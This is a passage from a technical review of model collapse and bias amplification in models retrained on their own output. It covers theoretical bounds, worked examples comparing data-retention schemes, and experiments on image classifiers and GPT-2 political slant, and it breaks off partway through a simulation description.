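Let n be the number of items per round, d the number of parameters and T the number of rounds. They proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the distance between the estimated and true parameters is at most

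C √(log(4d/δ) / n),

provided that n is at least

c (log T + 1)² log²(7dT/δ).

The bound on the error does not contain T, the number of rounds, but the amount of data needed per round grows slowly with T. With one parameter and 95% certainty, a million rounds require about 135 times as much data per round as ten rounds. The constants c and C depend on the model, so a developer can't use the formula to find a safe dataset size.

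The theorem assumes that the true distribution belongs to the model family, that every parameter setting gives a different distribution, and that all these distributions allow the same outcomes. Near the true parameters, the log-probabilities must change smoothly with the parameters, and the data must carry some information about every parameter. Barzilai and Shamir think that neural networks mostly meet these conditions, at least approximately. That seems optimistic for the last condition. In many networks, a developer can scale up the weights in one layer and scale down those in the next without changing the output, so both versions fit any data equally well.

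The first counterexample shows how accumulation can fail without smoothness. The real data are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The model has a parameter α that moves a small share of the probability, α/2, to the range between 2 and 3. Half of that share forms a spike, which can be anywhere in that range and gets extremely narrow as α increases.

In round 0 the fit is nearly perfect, with α around 1/(2n). But the model has a chance of roughly 1/(4n) of generating an item between 2 and 3, so about one synthetic batch in five contains at least one such item. The round 1 model can make that item extremely probable by putting the spike on it, and a narrow enough spike requires a large α. The single item then outweighs all the others, and the best fit moves far from the truth.

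The family of models in this example depends on n. In the second counterexample, a single family collapses at every sample size, and the number of rounds before collapse can grow as slowly as log log n, so collecting more data per round would hardly delay it. Barzilai and Shamir doubt that such a collapse could happen in a model whose output changes gradually with its parameters.

### Errors that push in the same direction

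Xu and colleagues describe repeated training as a random walk in which each round moves the estimate one step, and a larger dataset makes the step smaller. If the estimates are unbiased, the steps partly cancel, so datasets that grow only slightly faster than the round number are enough under replacement.

They then added a small bias. Each model estimates the average of data with standard deviation 1 and adds a shift of 1/√m, where m is the size of its dataset. The shift shrinks with more data but always has the same sign. Now, unless the datasets grow faster than the square of the round number, the probability that the estimate ends up far from the truth approaches one. This is because shifts in one direction add up in full, whereas random errors add up through their squares, which are proportional to 1/m.

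Accumulation limits this shift because the newest dataset is only a small part of the pool. With n items per round, the shift in round t moves the pool's average by 1/[(t + 1)√(nt)] standard deviations. The total over all rounds is at most 1.86/√n, or 0.19 standard deviations when n = 100.

A bias that does not shrink with more data is harder to contain. Suppose every model's output is shifted by the same amount b relative to its training data, because of its architecture or the developer's sampling method. Replacement then adds b to the total bias in every round, while accumulation adds b/(t + 1), as with the kernel noise. After ten models, the total bias is 10b under replacement and 2.9b under accumulation. After 100 models, it is 100b and 5.2b. In this simple case, accumulation greatly slows the growth of the bias but never stops it.

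Alemohammad and colleagues note that developers often sample in a way that favours typical, high-quality outputs. They varied the strength of this preference in a diffusion model of handwritten digits, while keeping the real digits in the training data. A stronger preference could make the generated digits more realistic but less varied, and FID still rose.

Skewed sampling may also explain part of the decline that Briesch and colleagues saw. They sampled at a temperature of 0.8, which favours likely tokens. For a normal distribution, this temperature cuts the variance of each new dataset by 20%. Under accumulation, that alone would reduce the standard deviation of the output by about 30% between the first model and the 50th. Logic expressions are not normally distributed, so the similarity to the study's 36% decline could be a coincidence. Still, much of the decline might come from the temperature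 rather than from accumulation. Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw no damage under accumulation even at 0.3, but they measured test loss after only three rounds.

### Selecting data with a narrow reference

Developers usually filter synthetic data before training on it. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when the filter is biased. The paper's example is a hospital or bank that can compare synthetic records only with its own, which cover a small part of the population.

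They started from Kazdan and colleagues' result for normal distributions. Without selection, accumulation keeps the variance from vanishing, but some error remains. They measure this error as the square of the Wasserstein distance, which is how far the items in one distribution would have to move to match another. With 100 items per round, the error settles at about 1.6% of the true variance.

Qiao and colleagues then let the developer keep only the outputs closest to a target, such as the hospital's typical patient. They proved that the mean moves to the target and the variance falls to zero, even though all the real data stay in the pool. The proof assumes normal distributions, a scoring rule with a local peak at the target, and a starting point close enough to that peak.

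If the selected items have half the variance of the model's output, round t multiplies the pool's variance by roughly 1 − 0.5/(t + 1). About 35% of the variance remains after round 9 and 11% after round 99. The variance falls much more slowly than under replacement, where it would halve every round, but it still approaches zero.

The model's distance from the real data is still bounded, because the model can't move further from that data than the target is. Accumulation has therefore avoided collapse under the bounded-error definition, even though the final model produces the same output over and over.

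Qiao and colleagues also trained diffusion models on images for ten rounds. They generated four candidates for every image they kept, then trained on fixed-size samples from the growing pool. They left the original photographs out of the pool and used them only as references for selection, which made this a harsher test than accumulation. When the reference set contained only aeroplanes, variety fell quickly.

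When the references were less extreme but still lopsided, results differed between datasets. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, choosing the candidates closest to the reference average gave a worse FID than choosing at random (116 against 106). On faces, it gave a better one (87 against 96), perhaps because even a biased sample of faces shows what most faces have in common. Combining references from several institutions without sharing the raw images lowered the CIFAR-10 FID to 71.

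### Adding fresh human data

Bakshi and Chakraborty analyzed a training loop that also receives new human data. They reduced a language model to its simplest task, estimating the probabilities of the next token in a given context. In each round, a share α of the data is fresh human text and the rest comes from the latest model. The developer can't tell human text from model text and discards the data from earlier rounds.

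If each round has n items, the expected squared error settles at

R₀ / [1 − (1 − 1/n)(1 − α)²],

where R₀ is the error of the first model. With 1,000 items per round, this is 5.2 times R₀ when 10% of the data is fresh, 2.3 times when 25% is fresh and 1.3 times when half is. Accumulation without any fresh data has a limit of about 1.64 times R₀ in large samples, by Dey and Donoho's result. To match it, a developer who discards old data would need about 37% fresh human data in every round.

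Bakshi and Chakraborty proved that when the datasets grow, any constant share of fresh data drives the error to zero, even without accumulation. The share can shrink in proportion to 1/t if the datasets grow in proportion to t². Keeping old synthetic data can be a drawback here, because early errors stay in the pool. In simulations of 200 rounds with a fresh share proportional to 1/t, models trained on accumulated data did not converge to the truth, even when the datasets grew as fast as t³.

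They found that accumulation alone cannot improve a model, which reflects a more general limit. They proved that, for a single round and a broad class of loss functions, no estimate from synthetic data can beat the best possible use of the original data.

One experiment trained a GPT-2 model on film plots from Wikipedia for ten rounds, starting with 1,000 plots. With synthetic plots alone, perplexity rose into the tens of thousands, although the dataset grew every round. When real and synthetic plots accumulated together, perplexity stayed in the hundreds; it did not improve and worsened little. The paper describes one of the two runs with fresh plots in contradictory ways, so the experiment is weak evidence about fresh data.

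Their theory also assumes that fresh human text always comes from the same distribution as the original. Bakshi and Chakraborty doubt that this will stay true, because people may pick up habits from the AI-written text they read.

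## How bias spreads through a pool of human and model labels

Test loss and variety are poor measures of which group or viewpoint a model favours. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2023) measured bias directly in a training pool that keeps growing as the model's own output is added.

In the running example, some users of a photo-tagging service write their own tags and others accept the model's suggestions. The developer later scrapes all the photos and tags from the web and trains a new model on them. If the old model tended to tag female doctors as nurses, the mistaken tags that users accepted become training examples for the new model.

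The pool starts with n₀ human-labelled examples. In each round, people label m new examples and the current model labels another k. Nothing leaves the pool, so in round t it holds

n_t = n₀ + t(m + k).

This differs from plain accumulation because fresh human data keep arriving, so the human share never falls below m/(m + k). The inputs are also always real, and the model supplies only the tag for a photo or the second half of a sentence that a person began.

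### Nurses and doctors

Suppose the pool contains photos of female healthcare workers, with two thirds labelled "nurse" and one third "doctor", and nothing in the photos shows which is which. The most accurate rule is to label every new photo "nurse", which is right 67% of the time. If a model follows this rule and adds as many newly labelled photos as the pool already holds, the share labelled "nurse" rises from 67% to 83%.

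A model could instead sample its labels, calling a random two thirds of the photos "nurse" and the rest "doctor". The pool would then stay at 67% "nurse", but the model's labels would be less accurate, matching the true ones only 56% of the time.

Accumulating data does little for the first model's users, because that model's output is 100% nurses from the start. The pool changes gradually. If each round adds a batch as large as the original one and no new human labels arrive, doctors still make up 17% of the pool in round 1 and 3% in round 10.

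### The calibration condition

Taori and Hashimoto give each labelled example a bias score, φ. In the nurse example, φ is 1 for "nurse" and 0 for "doctor", so its average over a dataset is the share of nurses. A training method is calibrated with error δ if the average score of the model's labels differs from the average score of its training data by at most δ:

|E[φ(x, y) − φ(x, f(x))]| ≤ δ.

Here x is an input, y is its label in the training data and f(x) is the model's label. The average is over both examples and repeated training runs. Because the labels in the pool change from round to round, the condition must hold for any labelling of the same kind of inputs. *Data Feedback Loops* calls this property "uniform faithfulness" in its published version and "consistent calibration" in its preprint (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022).

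The calibration condition compares a model's labels with those in its training data rather than with a neutral level. If 67% of the training photos are labeled "nurse" and the model gives that label to 67% of new photos, it is perfectly calibrated, even if that figure is unfair.

Sampling meets the condition if the model has learned the right probabilities. Picking the likeliest label may not meet it even then, and in the nurse example it gives an error of 33 percentage points. Some image classifiers always pick the likeliest label but still behave like samplers. These networks fit their training data exactly, including the labels that look arbitrary. If a third of a set of near-identical photos are labeled "doctor", such a network memorizes each label, and its labels for new photos tend to show a similar mix. This is a conjecture by Nakkiran and Bansal with experimental support, and the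 calibration argument for image classifiers depends on it.

### The bound on amplification

Let b_t be the difference in average score between the pool in round t and the human data, so that b₀ = 0. The pool in round t has three parts. The old pool has a difference of b_(t−1), the m human labels have a difference of zero, and the k labels from the latest model have a difference of at most b_(t−1) + δ. Averaging these gives

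b_t ≤ [n_(t−1) b_(t−1) + k(b_(t−1) + δ)] / n_t.

The difference stops growing once a new batch is no more biased than the pool it joins. That happens when k(b + δ) = (m + k)b, or b = kδ/m. The next model can add another δ of its own, so its bias exceeds that of the human data by at most

kδ/m + δ = [(m + k)/m] δ.

When 80% of the labels in each new batch come from the model, the ceiling on bias is five times the calibration error, regardless of the number of rounds. At 50%, the ceiling is twice the error.

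Without new human labels, m is zero and the ceiling disappears. The bound for round t becomes

δ(1 + k/n₁ + k/n₂ + … + k/n_t),

which grows like a logarithm. Fresh human labels are therefore what limits the bias in this proof, and keeping the old ones only slows its growth.

Even with fresh labels, a pool's bias takes a long time to reach its ceiling. At 80% model labels, the bias has covered only about 37% of the distance to the ceiling by the time the pool has grown to ten times its original size. For most realistic numbers of rounds, the size of δ therefore matters more than the ceiling.

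The proof assumes that the calibration error doesn't grow as the pool does, that the inputs always come from the same distribution, and that each round draws a new dataset with the right mixture of human and model labels. The real procedure adds to the old dataset instead, but Taori and Hashimoto expect the difference to matter little in large samples. They also assume that every model label is posted online. In practice, people post the outputs they like, which could add another bias.

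### Dogs and cooks

All their experiments use retraining. In the first, they made half the pictures in an image dataset dogs, nine times as many as in any other class, and measured how often the classifier answered "dog". They started with 50,000 pictures and added 5,000 per round for 90 rounds. The share of "dog" answers rose by only 0.8 percentage points with 80% model labels and by 0.3 points with 50%. Accuracy improved by 1.6 and 2.4 points respectively because each model had more data, so a developer who watched only accuracy would have missed the growing bias.

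In another version of the experiment, each model trained on a random 50,000 pictures from the pool, and the bias grew faster and came closer to the bound. Training on the full pool makes later models better calibrated, and the cap removes that benefit. In one run that started with only 20,000 pictures, and in which half the added labels came from humans, calibration probably improved enough to make the bias fall.

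Gender labels were much less stable. The imSitu dataset contains photos of activities such as cooking and jumping, with labels for who is doing them. Taori and Hashimoto selected activities in which 60% to 80% of the people were labelled female, with an overall share of 70%. The first model labelled 90% of the people female, before any model labels had entered the pool. After 16 rounds, the share was 97% with 80% model labels and 95% with 50% model labels. The bound was useless because, even with half human labels, it allowed a share of up to 70% + 2 × 20%, or 110%.

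The pool alone also explains little of the bias in the run with half human labels. At least 60% of the labels in the final pool were human, whether the run started with 20,000 photos, as the preprint says, or 50,000, as the published paper says. The pool's female share was therefore at most about 80%, yet the model's was 95%. Most of the excess came from the model exaggerating its training data, which storing human data does not prevent, however much is stored.

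In activities with a male majority, the female share fell instead. Where the real female share was 31%, the model's share fell below 10%. Averaging over all activities could have hidden both changes.

### Quotation marks and toxic text

Taori and Hashimoto fine-tuned GPT-2 to complete sentences from a collection of web text, much of it toxic. They began with 20,000 human completions, then added 1,000 human and 4,000 model completions in each of 13 rounds. They compared nucleus sampling, which picks each token at random from the more likely ones, with beam search, which looks for the most probable completion overall.

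Beam search produced repetitive text full of stray quotation marks, so they counted those. Human completions had 0.1 on average.

| Method | Quotation marks, first model | Quotation marks, last model | Toxic outputs, first model | Toxic outputs, last model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleus sampling | 0.4 | 0.6 | 14.5% | 14.5% |
| Beam search | 2.5 | 5.7 | 14.5% | 11.5% |

Beam search exceeded the bound. Its initial error was 2.4 quotation marks, and with these batch sizes the longer form of the bound allows 1.96 times that error after 13 rounds, for a total of about 4.8 marks. The last model produced 5.7. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because beam search isn't guaranteed to be calibrated, but it means that a developer can't safely estimate δ from the first model and treat the result as a limit.

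Toxicity fell under beam search because the first model was already less toxic than the human completions, 23% of which were toxic, and the loop amplified that difference too. In the preprint, Taori and Hashimoto suggest that the growing pool partly offset this fall because later models learned the higher human rate more accurately, so the real data made their output more toxic than it would otherwise have been.

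### Overfitting as a remedy

If networks that memorize their training data behave like samplers, overfitting should make beam search more stable. To test this, Taori and Hashimoto fine-tuned GPT-2 for five times as many steps, at ten times the learning rate. After 13 rounds, the average number of quotation marks was 0.8, compared with 5.7 without the extra training. Over the whole run, it grew by a factor of 1.4 rather than 2.3.

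Most of the gain appeared in the first round, when the overfitted model already used about 0.5 quotation marks instead of 2.5. This fits the theory, because the remedy reduces the error that each model adds.

Overfitting raised perplexity on unseen text from 32 to 599. A score for how well each completion matched its prompt fell from 0.35 to 0.26, and the share of five-token sequences copied from the training data rose from 11% to 25%. Nucleus sampling without overfitting was about as stable and copied only 2%, so it looks like the better choice wherever sampling is acceptable.

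Overfitting also kept toxicity closer to the human level. About 17% of the final outputs were toxic, compared with 11.5% for ordinary beam search. This is an improvement by the calibration measure, but few developers would want more toxic outputs. Overfitting could be a better remedy for a political lean, and Wang, Wu and colleagues later tried this on GPT-2.

### A worked example

The effect of each data scheme on a steady bias is easy to calculate. The following numbers are an illustration, not a published result.

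Suppose 60% of the items in a real dataset favour one side, giving it a lean of 0.60, where 0.50 is neutral. In each round, a model trains on the pool and produces a batch as large as the original dataset, with a lean 0.02 higher than the pool's. Ignoring sampling noise, let p_t be the pool's lean after t rounds, with p₀ = 0.60.

**Replacement.** The pool is simply the latest output:

p_t = p_(t−1) + 0.02.

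After ten rounds, the lean is 0.80.

**Preservation.** Real items make up 10% of every pool, and the latest output makes up the rest:

p_t = 0.1 × 0.60 + 0.9(p_(t−1) + 0.02).

The lean is 0.717 after ten rounds. It can never exceed 0.78, because at that point the real items lower the pool's lean as much as the model raises it.

**Accumulation.** The old pool has t batches and the new output adds one:

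p_t = [t × p_(t−1) + (p_(t−1) + 0.02)] / (t + 1) = p_(t−1) + 0.02/(t + 1).

The steps are 0.02/2, 0.02/3, 0.02/4 and so on. After ten rounds they add up to 0.04, for a lean of 0.640.

The last row of the table is for a pool that also receives fresh human data, as in Taori and Hashimoto. All earlier data stays in the pool, and 10% of each new batch is human data with a lean of 0.60.

| Scheme | Round 1 | Round 3 | Round 10 | Round 100 | Limit |
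|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 0.620 | 0.660 | 0.800 | 1.000 | 1 |
| Preservation, 10% real | 0.618 | 0.649 | 0.717 | 0.780 | 0.78 |
| Accumulation | 0.610 | 0.622 | 0.640 | 0.684 | 1 |
| Accumulation, 10% fresh real data | 0.609 | 0.619 | 0.633 | 0.662 | 0.78 |

Under plain accumulation, the lean rises logarithmically until it reaches 1, the highest possible score. With a fixed share of real data, the lean has a ceiling, which is the same whether those data are old or fresh. This ceiling is 0.60 + kδ/m in the notation of the bound, with nine model items for every real one.

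Accumulation is clearly better over the three to ten rounds that most experiments cover. Preservation is safer in the long run only in theory, because accumulation would need more than 12,000 rounds to reach preservation's ceiling of 0.78.

None of the four schemes moves the lean towards 0.50. If the models added no shift, every pool would stay at 0.60. The lean falls only if something else pushes it down, such as a model whose output is less biased than its training data. Accumulation would then slow the improvement too. With a shift of −0.02 per round, replacement would reach 0.50 in five rounds, while accumulation would still be at 0.56 after ten.

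The constant shift is a strong assumption. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) found that repeated fine-tuning rarely amplified a trait, and when it did, changing the random seed usually removed the amplification.

### When the model has a lean of its own

A shift that never weakens is also unlikely near the extremes. A more plausible model has a lean of its own, perhaps from its pretraining, and its output falls somewhere between that lean and the pool's. Suppose that its own lean is 0.80 and that each output moves a tenth of the way there:

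output = p + 0.1(0.80 − p).

At p = 0.60 this gives the same first shift of 0.02, but the shift shrinks as the pool approaches 0.80. Replacement multiplies the remaining distance to 0.80 by 0.9 each round. Accumulation multiplies it by 1 − 0.1/(t + 1), which is very close to 1 in late rounds.

| Scheme | Round 10 | Round 100 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 0.730 | 0.800 | 0.80 |
| Preservation, 10% real | 0.683 | 0.695 | 0.695 |
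| Accumulation | 0.637 | 0.669 | 0.80 |

Replacement and accumulation converge to the same lean, because the original data's share of the accumulated pool shrinks to zero. Accumulation converges extremely slowly, and the lean would be only 0.748 after a million rounds. Preservation changes the final value, which settles between the lean of the real data and the model's own. Accumulation passes that level after about 900 rounds.

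The nurse classifier is the extreme case. Its own lean is 100% nurses and its output goes all the way there at once.

Cognitive scientists have found a similar result in experiments where each person learns from the previous person's answers. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) describes the theory that if the learners follow Bayes' rule, the chain converges to their prior, meaning what they believed before seeing any data. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) applies this to language models that train on their own text, treating the model's built-in tendencies as the prior. Each generation passed on 50,000 passages, far more than in typical human experiments. This slowed the amplification of bias but did not eliminate it. These chains pass on only the newest data, so they match the replacement row.

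Filtering synthetic data can also introduce bias. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied linear regression in which an outside verifier, such as a person or a stronger model, rejects synthetic examples that disagree with its knowledge. They proved that the model converges to the centre of the verifier's knowledge, whether or not that centre is correct. A stricter verifier changes how quickly the model converges but not the point it converges to.

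Such a filter can still improve a model at first. Yi and colleagues trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own output, filtered by a verifier. Its digits then looked about as good as those from a model trained on all 60,000 real images, because the verifier added information that the small dataset lacked. Their theory predicts that such gains level off and may reverse if the verifier is biased.

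Those models trained only on the newest synthetic data, but accumulation leads to the same destination, as Qiao and colleagues proved for biased selection.

### Why random error behaves differently

Accumulation keeps the total error bounded in linear regression because random errors partly cancel, but a steady shift does not. If the biased models in the worked example were replaced with perfect samplers that each generate 1,000 items, the lean of the accumulated pool would vary from 0.60 only by chance, with a standard deviation of at most about 0.012 however many rounds followed. The biased models had already raised the lean by 0.04 by round 10. Larger batches would not correct this bias, since generating 100,000 items per round would shrink the random part to about 0.001 but leave the systematic part at 0.04.

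Fresh real data also work better against random error. Turgeman and Tirer studied a growing pool in which each new batch mixes real and synthetic items that the developer can't tell apart. For normally distributed data, they proved that any fixed share of real items, however small, eventually makes the estimates converge to the true values. If more than half of each batch is real, the estimated average improves as fast as it would with real data alone. With a smaller real share, it improves more slowly, and arbitrarily slowly as that share approaches zero.

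Their models fit the pool without systematically shifting the average. If the shift of 0.02 is added to a pool that receives 10% fresh real data, the random error still vanishes, but the bias settles 0.18 above that of the real data.

### The lean of the real data

In all these calculations, real data pull the pool towards their own bias, so they keep it neutral only if they are balanced themselves. If the original dataset had been balanced, accumulation would have held the pool at 0.54 after ten rounds instead of 0.64. Accumulation gives the same protection in both cases, and the results differ only because of the starting data.

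A developer with a biased pool could therefore add balanced human data. Suppose that the original dataset still has a lean of 0.60 and the models still add 0.02, but 10% of each new batch is fresh human data with a lean of 0.50. The lean still rises, eventually settling at 0.68. If half of each batch is balanced human data, the lean falls to about 0.55 after ten rounds and eventually to 0.52. The remaining 0.02 persists because the models keep adding their own shift, and removing it requires changing the models or filtering their output.

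## Political slant in GPT-2 over ten rounds of news writing

If the original data are balanced, accumulation should keep the training pool fairly close to neutral, but it cannot remove a lean the model already has. An experiment in *Bias Amplification*, by Wang, Wu and colleagues, tests this. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on equal numbers of articles from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news outlets, had it generate its own training data for ten rounds, and compared accumulation with preservation and overfitting.

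### How the loop worked

The team drew 1,518 articles from a collection of US political news published between 2012 and 2018, with 506 from each type of outlet. The ratings came from AllSides, which rates media bias with the help of experts from both parties and members of the public. AllSides rates whole outlets, so a neutral report in a right-leaning newspaper still counts as right-leaning.

In round 0, the team fine-tuned GPT-2 on these articles for five passes. They then cut each original article into blocks of 64 tokens, gave the model one block at a time, and had it write the next 64 tokens. They joined the continuations into a synthetic article about as long as the original. In the main experiment, the model always chose the most probable next token. The 1,518 synthetic articles became the training data for the next round.

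The prompts were therefore real and balanced in every round, even when the team applied no remedy, so any growth in slant came from the model. Neighbouring passages in a synthetic article seldom fit together, because each continues a different block. Some of the incoherence in the output comes from this method and was there from the start.

Each round probably continued from the previous model's weights, because the theory in *Bias Amplification* describes a single set of weights that changes from round to round. The appendix is less clear, since it mentions saving each model to generate the next dataset but not to serve as the starting point for the next round.

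Continuing from the previous round's weights, rather than retraining, increases how much each remedy exposes the model to the real articles. With accumulation, the round 10 model has made 55 passes over them, five in each of 11 rounds, while a retrained model would have made only five. With 10% preservation, the continued model has made the equivalent of about ten passes, and a retrained model would have made about half a pass.

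### Measuring slant

To score the output, the team trained a classifier to label articles as left-leaning, centre-leaning or right-leaning. They tried four small language models and chose RoBERTa, which had a macro F1 score of 0.92 on test articles, compared with 0.86 for the next best model. For each label, F1 combines the share of articles given the label that actually belong to it with the share of articles belonging to it that the classifier finds. Macro F1 is the average over the three labels.

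The classifier is accurate enough to detect large changes but not to establish neutrality. In the worst case, where every error is a false right-leaning label, it would label about 41% of a balanced set right-leaning instead of 33%. The real errors are probably less one-sided, but the team tested the classifier on human-written articles, which GPT-2's output soon stopped resembling.

One example begins with an NBC News article about Donald Trump's immigration policy, which the classifier rated 99% likely to be left-leaning. The round 0 version replaced "undocumented immigrants" with "illegal immigrants", and the classifier rated it over 99% likely to be centre-leaning. By round 4, the text repeatedly called the president "a man of action" and attributed Trump's travel ban to Barack Obama. The classifier rated this version over 99% likely to be right-leaning. The round 10 version was largely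 the words "the president" repeated dozens of times, and was rated 58% right-leaning and 41% centre-leaning.

The team interpreted the sequence as a steady move to the right, and the change in vocabulary supports this interpretation. But the round 4 text contains only a few political phrases, repeated many times. A model that repeats itself can fill a whole article with one mildly partisan sentence, so some of the measured slant may result from the decline in quality.

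### Right-leaning output after ten rounds

| Model | Right-leaning output |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 before fine-tuning | 46.8% |
| Round 0, trained on the balanced articles | 53.7% |
| No remedy, round 6 (the peak) | 67.6% |
| Preservation, round 10 | 41.9% |
| Accumulation, round 10 | 42.7% |
| Balanced output | 33.3% |

Before the experiment, GPT-2 already leaned right. Training it on balanced articles increased the lean by seven points, and six rounds of training on synthetic data without a remedy added another 14.

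Preservation and accumulation both left the model less right-leaning than it was in round 0, and even less so than the original GPT-2, so they reduced the bias rather than only slowing its growth. The result still falls short of neutrality, because the right-leaning share under accumulation was nine points above the neutral share of one third, and chance variation with 1,518 articles accounts for only about 2.5 points either way.

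The gap between the two remedies is only 12 articles, too small to rank them, and it comes from one run of each. The study's 66 models correspond to six sequences of 11 rounds. Three sequences used different ways of generating text without a remedy, and the other three each used a remedy. None continued training GPT-2 on only the human-written articles, so it isn't clear how the slant would have changed without synthetic text. More passes over balanced articles might have reduced it just as much.

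The right-leaning share also doesn't show how the remaining articles divide between left and centre. If 35% of the accumulated model's articles were centre-leaning, for example, only 22% would be left-leaning, about half as many as leaned right. A fall in the right-leaning share could therefore come entirely from a rise in centre-leaning articles.

Overfitting did worse. The team trained for 25 passes per round instead of five and turned off weight decay, a setting that discourages large weights. Bias grew more slowly in the early rounds but not in the later ones, and the text deteriorated faster than with no remedy. Taori and Hashimoto had found overfitting more useful, but their pool received new human-written text in every round. In this experiment, the training data after round 0 came from the previous model, so overfitting meant memorizing that model's mistakes.

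The direction of the slant is probably specific to GPT-2 and this task. Wang, Wu and colleagues cite several studies that found a left-leaning bias in newer models such as ChatGPT and Gemini. Most of these studies asked the models to answer political questionnaires or rate news content. The same kind of training loop might push those models to the left.

### Why perplexity improved as the text decayed

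The team also measured text quality with an existing gibberish detector, which scored each sentence from 0 to 3, where 3 is clean text, 2 is mildly garbled, 1 is a jumble of words and 0 is noise. An article's text quality index is the average of its sentence scores.

They compared this with the perplexity of the synthetic text. The appendix follows a passage through the rounds for each of three generation methods: the deterministic method of the main experiment, and beam search and nucleus sampling, which Taori and Hashimoto also used. The passages score as follows.

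| Method | Measure | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | Quality | 2.58 | 2.44 | 2.01 | 1.24 |
| | Perplexity | 6.7 | 5.8 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Beam search | Quality | 2.26 | 2.26 | 1.07 | 0.93 |
| | Perplexity | 8.0 | 5.4 | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| Nucleus sampling | Quality | 2.47 | 2.31 | 2.20 | 1.59 |
| | Perplexity | 19.1 | 14.2 | 18.6 | 27.5 |

The human-written passages scored 2.81 and 2.70 for quality. Under the deterministic method, the model went from a plausible but invented report of air strikes in Syria to repeating "the Iraqi" over and over. Its perplexity fell even though lower perplexity normally means better text.

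Repetition explains this, because once a phrase has appeared five times in a row, a language model gives a very high probability to a sixth. Suppose every token in a passage has a probability of 1/8, which gives a perplexity of 8. If repetition made every second token certain, perplexity would fall to the square root of 8, or about 2.8, even though half the passage would be padding. The randomness in nucleus sampling makes such repetition less common, and in the example that used it, perplexity had risen by round 10.

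Shumailov and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring how well each model predicted human-written text, a score that a model can't improve by repeating itself. Perplexity on a model's own output is a poor measure of quality. A developer who relied on it here would have concluded that the deterministic loop was improving the model.

Preservation and accumulation both prevented most of the decline in the text quality index. This may also have reduced the slant, if repetition was inflating the right-leaning share.

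### Starting from centrist articles only

In a revised version of the preprint, the team added a second experiment that replaced the balanced articles with 1,518 from centrist outlets and compared preservation with no remedy. They chose preservation because it had been the most effective and most efficient remedy in the main experiment. They did not test accumulation here.

Preservation again kept the text readable, but the share of centre-leaning output rose from 72.9% in round 0 to 88.2% in round 10. Wang, Wu and colleagues conclude that preservation can prevent collapse without preventing bias amplification.

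Whether this counts as amplification depends on the reference point. The lean grew by 15 points compared with the round 0 model. But every real article came from a centrist outlet, so the model moved towards the composition of its training data without going past it. It was becoming more accurate by Taori and Hashimoto's calibration standard.

The same tendency may explain why the remedies reduced right-leaning output in the main experiment. Suppose that every model after round 0 reproduces the political mix of its training pool. Under accumulation, the round 1 pool is half real articles, 33.3% of which lean right, and half round 0 output, 53.7% of which leans right. The share of right-leaning output would therefore be 43.5% in round 1 and stay there in every later round. Under preservation, one eleventh of each pool is real, so the gap between the output's political mix and that of the real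 articles would shrink by an eleventh each round, to 39% of its original size after ten rounds.

| Experiment | Real data | Round 0 output | Round 10, calculated | Round 10, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulation, balanced articles (right-leaning share) | 33.3% | 53.7% | 43.5% | 42.7% |
| Preservation, balanced articles (right-leaning share) | 33.3% | 53.7% | 41.2% | 41.9% |
| Preservation, centrist articles (centre-leaning share) | 100% | 72.9% | 89.6% | 88.2% |

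All three calculated values are within 1.5 points of the measured ones. Some of this agreement must be luck, because the calculation treats outlet ratings as the classifier's labels and ignores any shift that later models add. For training without a remedy, it predicts that right-leaning output stays at 53.7%, but it climbed to 67.6%. So the real articles must have done more than dilute the synthetic ones. They may also have limited the shift that each new model added, perhaps by keeping the text coherent.

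Still, mixing in the original data is enough to explain the size of the improvement, without assuming that either remedy has a special ability to correct bias. If this explanation is right, applying accumulation to the centrist articles would have raised centre-leaning output to about 86%.

The calculation also shows a weakness of accumulation that did not appear in the earlier worked example, where each model added a small shift and accumulation did better than preservation for thousands of rounds. In this experiment, most of the bias entered in round 0, and accumulation kept that first biased batch in the pool permanently. If later models added no further bias, preservation would continue to approach a third, while accumulation would stay at 43.5%.

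Wang, Wu and colleagues suggest choosing real articles to offset the bias, for example by drawing more from the under-represented side. They warn that this adds sampling error, which could contribute to collapse. That risk seems manageable when each side has hundreds of articles, but more serious when a group has only a few.

### A gradient that reinforces the bias

It is odd that balanced articles made GPT-2 lean further right. The team's explanation begins by splitting the model's weights in round t into an unbiased part and a biased part:

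θ_t = θ_unbiased + θ_biased.

Training moves the weights a small step against the gradient of the loss, ∇L, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The part of the gradient that lies along the existing bias is

c = (θ_biased / ‖θ_biased‖) · ∇L,

where ‖θ_biased‖ is the length of the biased part. If c is negative, strengthening the bias reduces the loss, so training strengthens it. With a biased part of length 2, a learning rate of 0.1 and c = −0.5, one step increases the length to 2.05.

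The articles don't have to be biased for this to happen. If the weights that produce right-leaning text also help produce some other feature of news writing, such as its tone or sentence structure, training on any news will strengthen them. The team calls this "bias projection". In the 2024 preprint, they state a theorem that bias amplification occurs when bias projection is present and nothing in the loss function counteracts it.

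This explanation is coherent but predicts very little. It amounts to the claim that the biased part grows if training increases it and nothing counteracts the increase. It gives no way to tell which datasets make c negative, or to find the biased part of a real network. A longer biased part also need not mean more biased output, since the rest of the network changes too. The revised preprint presents the argument more modestly, as a theoretical intuition.

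The team also proposes a new loss function that penalizes negative values of c and rewards positive ones, but did not use it in any of the remedies tested on GPT-2.

A simpler explanation for at least part of the shift is that always choosing the most probable token can turn a slight preference into a consistent one, as with the classifier that labels every healthcare worker a nurse. If GPT-2 assigned only slightly higher probabilities to right-leaning continuations for many of the prompts, its output could lean right much more often than those probabilities would suggest.

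### The weighted-likelihood simulation

To show that bias can grow without sampling error, the team ran a simulation with numbers between 0 and 1 in place of articles. They used beta distributions, a family of curves in which Beta(α, β) has a mean of α/(α + β) and a height proportional to

x^(α−1) (1 − x)^(β−1).

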